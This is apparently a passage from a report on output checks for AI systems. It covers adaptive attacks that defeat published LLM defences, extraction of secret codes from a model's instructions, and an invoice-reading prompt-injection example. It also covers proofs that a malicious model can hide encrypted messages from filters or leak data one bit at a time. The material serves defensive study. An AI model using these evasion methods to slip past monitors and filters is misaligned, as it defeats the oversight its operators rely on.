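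Later evaluations of language models had similar results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences, most of them in more than 90 per cent of attempts, although the papers introducing those defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences let through as little as 1 per cent of a fixed set of known attacks but over 95 per cent of adaptive ones. Human attackers in a competition with more than 500 participants found successful attacks in every scenario. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, each in over half of attempts.

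| Evaluation | Year | Defences tested | Defences bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 2017 | 10 | 10 |
| *Obfuscated Gradients* | 2018 | 9 | 7 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 2020 | 13 | 13 |
| Zhan and colleagues | 2025 | 8 | 8 |
| Nasr and colleagues | 2025 | 12 | 12 |

These figures don't measure the failure rate of output checks in general, because many of the defences changed the model, its training or its instructions instead of checking its output. The researchers also chose which defences to attack, and assumed attackers with plenty of computing power. The results are still a strong reason to distrust any defence that has been tested only against a fixed list of known attacks. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the same warning about much of the academic work.

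Some defences resist attacks better. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) describes a step after the model that slightly changes its confidence scores to mislead attackers who use them to guide their search. With one version, the model classified 81 per cent of attacked images correctly, but only 57 to 63 per cent once attackers adapted to the defence. With another version, accuracy fell only from 78 to about 76 per cent. But this defence works only against attackers who rely on the scores, and its designers also designed the adaptive attacks.

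A more recent experiment seems to be strong evidence for fixed output rules. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a language model three secret codes and had an automated attacker that learned from each response try to extract them. Instructions telling the model to keep the codes secret failed after at most 277 rounds of ten attacks. A filter on users' inputs failed after 39 rounds. But a fixed rule that blocked any answer containing text from the model's confidential instructions let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

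According to the researchers, this is because the input filter has to recognise endless ways of asking for a secret, while the output rule only has to look for a few known strings. Deutsche Telekom similarly argues that limiting outputs works better against attacks than limiting inputs.

The perfect score is much less impressive than it looks because the researchers counted a leak only if an answer contained the secret text word for word, which is almost exactly what the rule blocked. If the model had spelled a code backwards, both the rule and the scoring would have missed it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation for encoded and reworded secrets. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing. With all the other defences combined but no output rule, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted some of the instructions, but none extracted a code.

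An attacker can get past a ban on known bad outputs by disguising them, but this doesn't work against a list of permitted outputs. If someone writes a fraudster's account number backwards, it still isn't on the list of supplier accounts, so the company doesn't pay.

### Theoretical limits

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) tries to prove that no filter can stop every harmful text, starting with computer code. Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as causing harm. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, but checking unfamiliar programs is hard in practice too.

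Their second argument also covers texts of limited length. Suppose a bank's chatbot must not reveal customers' balances. A user could agree with the chatbot on a code in which "We open at nine" means "The balance is 900 euros". A filter that judges sentences by what they mean to this user would have to block "We open at nine". Since a code could link any permitted sentence to any forbidden one, a filter that accounts for every possible code must either permit everything or block everything.

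This proof assumes that the model can apply any code it is given, that the user can decode the result, and that the filter has no information about the code. A filter that also reads the user's messages may find the code there. Anthropic's newer classifier, for example, scores questions and answers together. The proof also covers only what a text tells its reader, not what software does with the text. Accounting software, for example, pays whatever account number is in the field, regardless of any secret meaning.

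Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can assemble something harmful from parts that are harmless on their own. A fraudster can similarly split a large payment into smaller ones. Five invoices for 40,000 euros each pass a ceiling of 50,000, although a single invoice for 200,000 would fail. A limit on the daily total would stop this.

The strictest filter considered allows only a small set of texts that people have approved in advance. A secret message in code would almost never match one of these by chance. But if a model cooperates, it can use just two permitted answers to convey a long text over many questions, one binary digit at a time. Approving every output in advance therefore controls what each output does, but not everything a long series of outputs could reveal.

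Amer and colleagues show more exactly when a perfect check is possible. If a model can produce every finite text, a check that blocks all forbidden texts and passes all permitted ones exists only if some procedure can decide which texts are forbidden. Such a procedure is easy to write for rules about the form of a text, such as a list of banned phrases. No procedure can decide this for some rules about meaning, such as a ban on all false statements of arithmetic. For those rules, any check that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

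If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect check always exists in principle, because it could be a finite list of all forbidden texts, though compiling or using that list may be impossible. In the proof, possible texts also count equally regardless of how often they occur, so a check can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still almost never be wrong in everyday use.

Amer and colleagues also prove that a program can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it can observe every action and stop it in time. In the invoice system, a short program can make sure that no payment goes to an unlisted account, even though a perfect check on the system's summaries may be impossible.

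*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any language model there could be another whose outputs are harmful, but which no filter with a realistic amount of computing can tell apart from the original's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even on many computers at once. A language model makes random choices between words. The model in the proof replaces this randomness with an encrypted message that looks random and whose key is the solution to such a puzzle. Because the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, it can't tell the model's text from normal text.

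The proof relies on the unproven but widely accepted assumption that such puzzles exist. It also concerns a model that is itself malicious, not an honest model that an outsider has tricked, and it defines harm by a hidden message that takes enormous computation to read. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in a contrived way and that a filter is trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to identify. Their result therefore rules out a guarantee that covers all models and all kinds of harm, but not a check on account numbers.

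Experiments suggest that text filters also have practical limits. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, 2026), the rate of harmful outputs fell as filters used more computing but consistently levelled off above zero.

### What a check still achieves under attack

A check that attackers can get past may still be worth having because it limits what they can gain. A payment ceiling of 50,000 euros lets through a forged invoice for 49,000 but blocks one for 500,000. If the company also limits each invoice to twice the supplier's usual amount, a fraudster imitating a supplier that normally bills 1,800 euros can get at most 3,600 per invoice.

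The limit also affects whether an attack is worthwhile. Suppose a forged invoice costs the fraudster 50 euros to prepare, and one in 20 succeeds. The fraudster's expected takings per attempt are up to 2,500 euros with a ceiling of 50,000 euros, and up to 180 euros with a limit of 3,600 euros. If a second check then reduces the success rate to one in 100, the expected takings fall to at most 36 euros, less than the cost of the attempt. Neither the 3,600-euro limit nor the second check alone would have made this fraud unprofitable.

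This works less well when attempts take almost no effort. The automated attacker in the experiment by Deep and colleagues needed between 390 and 2,770 attempts to defeat each of the defences that failed, which software can make easily. A company can make repeated attempts harder by blocking accounts after several rejections, or by having someone investigate an unusual number of rejections. Both measures require the company to record rejections.

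Limits on physical actions can also prevent harm without identifying the attack. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, built a system for simulated insulin pumps that predicts dangerous blood glucose levels and corrects the commands that would cause them. The system prevented harm in 92.8 per cent of hazardous cases, compared with 50.9 per cent using rules alone and 52.7 per cent using data alone. These figures are averages over accidental faults and attacks, so an attacker who studied the system might succeed more often.

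Deutsche Telekom is therefore right that output checks help against both threats. But a detection rate measured on accidental errors is very weak evidence of how well a check detects attacks, so a company needs to estimate separately how much an attacker who knows how the check works could still take.

### Attacks that cause false alarms

An attacker may also want a check to reject correct outputs. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a spam filter block legitimate messages, which does harm even if the attacker gets nothing past the filter.

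The attack on trackers by Jia and colleagues can also make a parked car seem to move into the road, so that a self-driving car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. The car behind may then crash into it, so braking is not a safe default if an attacker can trigger it at will.

In a company that pays invoices, an attacker could overload the clerks who review rejected invoices. If someone sends 1,000 fake invoices in a day and a clerk needs five minutes for each, reviewing them takes about 83 hours. Real invoices wait, and tired clerks may start approving whatever looks normal, so a forgery sent then would be more likely to get through. Stricter checks would make this attack easier, because they would send more of the fake invoices to a clerk.

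Developers therefore need to measure how much a check disrupts normal service as well as what it prevents. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses three measures: how much safer a monitor makes the system, how much danger remains, and how much the system's performance suffers. The same measures would be useful when an attacker is trying to make each of them as bad as possible.

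The fallback largely determines how much damage false alarms can do. Stopping an insulin pump protects a patient with low blood glucose but harms one with high blood glucose, so an attacker who can trigger the stop can injure the second patient. With invoices, the company can automatically return anything from an unknown sender and ask for an order number. It can also limit how many rejected invoices from one sender reach the clerks each day. A flood from a single address would then delay only that sender's invoices.

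## Combining checks and judging how much robustness they add

Since every check misses some errors, developers often use several. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss the same errors.

Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of errors, and the company holds a payment if either check rejects it. If the misses are independent, 1 per cent of errors get past both checks. But suppose a fifth of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a crease that misleads both. Both checks miss these errors, which make up 2 per cent of the total. Each check also misses another 8 per cent, and if these misses are independent, both checks miss about 0.64 per cent (0.08 × 0.08). Together, the two checks miss about 2.6 per cent of errors.

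In general, if each check misses a share m of errors, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, then n checks together miss about

βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ

If a model misreads 500 of 10,000 invoices, 5 of the errors would get past two independent checks, but 13 would get past the two checks that have some misses with a common cause. Adding a third check of the same kind would reduce the 13 only to 10, because the first term stays the same however many checks the company adds. Halving the share of misses with a common cause would reduce the 13 to 9, which is slightly better than adding the third check.

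Adding checks also adds false alarms. For the next table, we assume that the checks are independent and that each one misses 10 per cent of errors and rejects 2 per cent of correct outputs.

| Arrangement | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 2% |
| Two checks, either can reject | 1% | 4.0% |
| Two checks, both must reject | 19% | 0.04% |
| Three checks, any can reject | 0.1% | 5.9% |
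| Three checks, two must reject | 2.8% | 0.12% |

Requiring two out of three checks to reject an output lets through fewer bad outputs and blocks fewer good ones than a single check does, but it triples the number of checks to run and maintain.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers have long tried to get independent failures by having different people write the same program. In N-version programming, N teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the result that most of the programs give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

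Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if their failures had been independent.

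Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent the programs from failing together. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California 936 times. If these failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases.

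Redundancy still helped a great deal. By the published counts, an average program failed on 702 of the million tests, and an average pair failed together on about 13. Comparing two programs would therefore have exposed at least 98 per cent of an average program's failures. It might have exposed more, since Knight and Leveson counted a shared failure even if the two wrong results differed. But if the programs had failed independently, an average pair would have shared only about 0.4 failures, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk of a shared failure by a factor of about 36.

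The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

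A company can test for shared failures by running both of its checks on past errors. If each check misses 20 out of 200 errors, the two would share about 2 misses if they were independent and about 5 if they had a common cause of failure like the one in the example. Independent checks would share five or more misses in only about 3 per cent of such samples, so 200 errors are enough to give the company good reason to suspect a common cause.

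Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently in systems that must almost never fail. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two programs fail together at most once in a billion runs, engineers would need about three billion runs without both failing at once.

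Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the same objection for AI. They accept that combining different systems usually improves reliability, but argue that nobody can reliably calculate by how much. Some situations are hard for every system to interpret, and these don't become negligible as engineers collect more examples. So if two systems each fail once in 10,000 uses, multiplying the rates to get a joint failure once in 100 million doesn't give a reliable estimate.

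### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made it much less expensive to write several versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this again. Developers also use one language model to check another. Both practices work less well if the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same errors, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings.

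| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both models err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same basic design. But choosing models from different companies doesn't ensure that they make different errors. Two HELM models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

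More accurate models also shared more of their errors. One likely reason is that they get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on questions with an especially plausible wrong answer. Some of the shared "errors" may also come from questions whose official answer is wrong. If newer models follow the same pattern, they will make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will pass a check that accepts an answer when two models agree on it.

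Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because they rejected correct answers to questions they got wrong. A company that uses one model to measure another's error rate therefore needs to check some of the verdicts against known answers.

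### Choosing checks that miss different errors

Checks are most likely to miss different errors if they use different data, sensors or principles. The next table shows which of three errors each of four checks on the invoice reader would catch. The forgery in the table is a copy of a real invoice with only the account number changed.

| Check | Crease hides the decimal point in the amount | Hidden instruction makes the model return a fraudster's account | Forged invoice shows a fraudster's account |
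|---|---|---|---|
| Second model reads the same file | Probably not | Perhaps | No |
| Check digits of the account number | No | No | No |
| Amount must match the purchase order | Yes | No | No |
| Account must match the supplier list | No | Yes | Yes |

The purchase order and the supplier list together catch all three errors, although neither does so alone. They complement each other better than independent checks would. In an extreme case, two checks that each miss half of all errors can together miss none, if they miss different halves. A developer who already has one check should look for another that catches what the first misses, even if it catches few errors overall.

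When the checks are automated, the main question is often whether they rely on the same information about their surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby describe proposals for self-driving cars in which a second system checks the planned manoeuvre. If both systems use the same list of detected objects, and a pedestrian is missing from it, the second system will approve a manoeuvre that hits the pedestrian. Giving the second system its own sensors, or at least its own recognition software, reduces this risk. Its software can be simpler, because it can keep the car away from an object without distinguishing a bicycle from a pedestrian. However, the two systems' detections will sometimes differ when nothing is wrong, which causes false alarms.

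A system with different sensors also needs a sound way to combine their results. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car's cameras, radar and lidar gave enough warning, and the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. But the software that combined their results never determined where she was going, because it switched between sensors and their classifications kept changing between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

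### The order of checks

If every output has to pass all the checks, their order doesn't affect which outputs get through. It affects only the time and money spent on checking, so the quick and inexpensive checks should come first. If c is the time or money a check takes per output and r is the share of outputs it rejects, the total for two independent checks is lowest when the one with the lower c/r runs first. The saving is small if few outputs fail, because a first check that rejects 6 per cent still leaves 94 per cent for the second to examine.

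A company saves much more if the first check decides which outputs the second examines, as when clerks review only flagged invoices. But then both checks must reject an output to stop it, and in the table above this arrangement misses 19 per cent of errors. The first check therefore needs a high detection rate, even if it raises more false alarms, because the second can remove them.

At least one check has to examine the output in its final form. Suppose the software confirms that an invoice for 49,000 is under the ceiling of 50,000 euros, then notices that the currency is pounds and converts the amount. At 1.15 euros to the pound, the company pays 56,350 euros. For the same reason, an output that the system has clipped, corrected or regenerated should go through every check again.

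For machines, mild interventions should usually come before drastic ones. Bloomfield and Rushby take nuclear power stations as a model. An operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a shutdown system stops the plant if that intervention fails. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard of reliability. Shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and the limitation system makes them less frequent.

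The same idea applies to a car. The main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A simple emergency system, which can't tell a box from a rock, would brake hard at the last moment. A safety system between the two could treat the object as an unknown obstacle and change lanes earlier, so the emergency system wouldn't need to act.

### The fallback has to be safe too

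A check prevents harm only if the response to a rejection is safer than using the output. Swedish railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If they disagreed for too long, the system disconnected, which was acceptable only because backup procedures allowed the aircraft to continue flying and land.

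Stopping isn't always safe, even on the ground. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. A car that stops whenever its checks disagree may protect its passengers but block an ambulance.

The fallback can also cause more errors than the checks miss. If the two checks with a common cause each have a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, they would reject 487 of the 500 misread invoices and, if their false alarms are independent, about 376 correct ones. If clerks mishandle 2 per cent of these 863 invoices, they make about 17 errors, while the checks miss 13. Improving the clerks' instructions might then prevent more errors than adding a third check.

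A fallback also shouldn't depend on the part that failed. If the invoice reader can't connect to the supplier list, running the model again won't help. The company needs to decide in advance whether payments then stop or continue without the check. Payments to new accounts should stop, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the check by making the list unavailable. Small payments to long-standing suppliers could probably continue for a few hours.

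### How much the Deutsche Telekom score rewards a check

Assessors have to decide how much credit to give even a useful check. Deutsche Telekom's questionnaire calculates this in advance. It compares a required robustness score with an actual one, both on a scale from 0 to 5. The actual score is the average of the scores for process, AI model and data.

The top answer on output checks earns 2 points, at a weight of 19.4 per cent within the process part. The paper's appendix multiplies the weighted sum of the process answers by 2.67 to put it on the 0–5 scale. A top answer therefore adds

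2 × 0.194 × 2.67 ≈ 1.04

to the process part and a third of that, about 0.35, to the actual robustness score. A stochastic filter adds half as much, about 0.17.

The appendix seems to contain a mistake, because with the printed points the best possible process answers add up to only 4.31 instead of 5. The factor of 2.67 would give almost exactly 5 if the questionnaire gave 2 points instead of 1 for using the model to support a human decision. Correcting the factor instead would raise the value of the top answer on output checks only from 0.35 to 0.40, so the mistake makes little difference here.

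A more serious weakness is that any check earns the same 0.35, however well it works. If a model misreads 500 invoices, a rule that catches 5 per cent of the errors leaves 475 of them, and a rule that catches 95 per cent leaves 25. Adding a second check that catches the remaining errors earns no further credit.

This can decide whether a project passes. In the paper's invented example, a project needs a score of 3.24 to count as sufficiently robust, and it reaches 3.27. If 0.35 of that came from a rule that catches only 5 per cent of errors, the project would pass only because of that rule, since it would score 2.92 without it.

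The number of possible outputs affects the score separately, in the data part. A restricted output adds 0.17 to the overall score and a nearly unlimited one subtracts 0.17. A yes/no classifier with a rule that accepts both answers therefore gains about half a point. A text generator with a good stochastic filter gains almost nothing, because the deduction for its nearly unlimited output offsets the gain from the filter.

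Deutsche Telekom designed the questionnaire for the earliest possible stage of a project, when there may be no model to test and nobody can know the detection rate. Asking whether anyone has planned an output check is still useful then. Experts who tried the questionnaire said it drew attention to robustness, which projects had mostly treated as part of accuracy. The company also requires technical tests before a new application goes into use, ideally to confirm that the chosen measures work.

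The questionnaire has no place for the results of testing an output check, although a separate question gives points based on how the model behaves under attack. A simple improvement would be to multiply the 0.35 by the check's measured detection rate once it is available. The weak rule would then earn 0.02 and the strong one 0.33. Checks meant to stop fraud would need a second figure for forgeries.

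### What other assessments ask for

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, takes a different approach. It first appeared in German in July 2021, a few months after the Telekom paper. The assessment starts with how much protection an application needs. For each kind of risk, the developer then sets objectives, chooses criteria for meeting them, documents the measures taken, and reaches an overall judgement. Robustness, intercepting errors at the model level, and functional safety each have their own assessment.

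Setting the criteria first makes it harder to get credit for a useless check. If the criterion is that at most one payment in 10,000 may go to a wrong account, a limit on payment size doesn't help meet it. This approach takes more work than filling in a questionnaire, and a developer can still choose criteria that are too easy to meet.

Guidance on functional safety, the field concerned with preventing dangerous malfunctions, calls for an argument rather than a score. In an assurance case, engineers state what a system must never do and give evidence for each step of their argument that it won't. Bloomfield and Rushby give a check the most credit if engineers can verify it without relying on AI. For example, a conventional navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area. They give much less credit to a check that needs AI to recognise pedestrians, even if its braking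 rules are provably correct.

The same paper mentions two standards that apply this thinking. F3269-17, for unmanned aircraft, supports guarding complex functions with simpler monitors. UL 4600, for autonomous products, requires developers to track signs that their safety argument may be wrong. If a car is supposed to stay a metre away from pedestrians, frequent violations are a warning even if nobody has been hurt. The company could similarly investigate every wrong payment that a clerk stops at the last moment, because the earlier checks missed it.

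In December 2025, Germany's standards body, DIN, published free guidance on monitoring AI systems in use, *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (DIN SPEC 91527). Its full title limits it to "non-adversarial performance degradations", which excludes attacks. The guidance is therefore relevant to a scanner that gradually gets dirty, but following it would not show that the invoice reader can withstand a fraudster.

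The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight (Article 14) and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). These obligations do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards are ready.

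Those standards matter because the law is vague. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and as much resilience to errors as possible, but sets no measures or thresholds. The only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted by November 2025 gives a general overview of methods for neural networks. It could therefore be hard for a developer to prove compliance or for an authority to prove a violation.

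Tamponi and colleagues propose more specific standards that state which aspect of performance must remain stable and which disturbances it must withstand. An invoice reader is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, but the company that owns it could still use this approach. It might require the system to pay the correct amount for at least 99.9 per cent of creased or smudged invoices, and never to pay an account missing from the supplier list, whatever the invoice contains. The company can test the first requirement on a few thousand damaged invoices. To check the second, it would need to review the payment software and everyone who can change the list.
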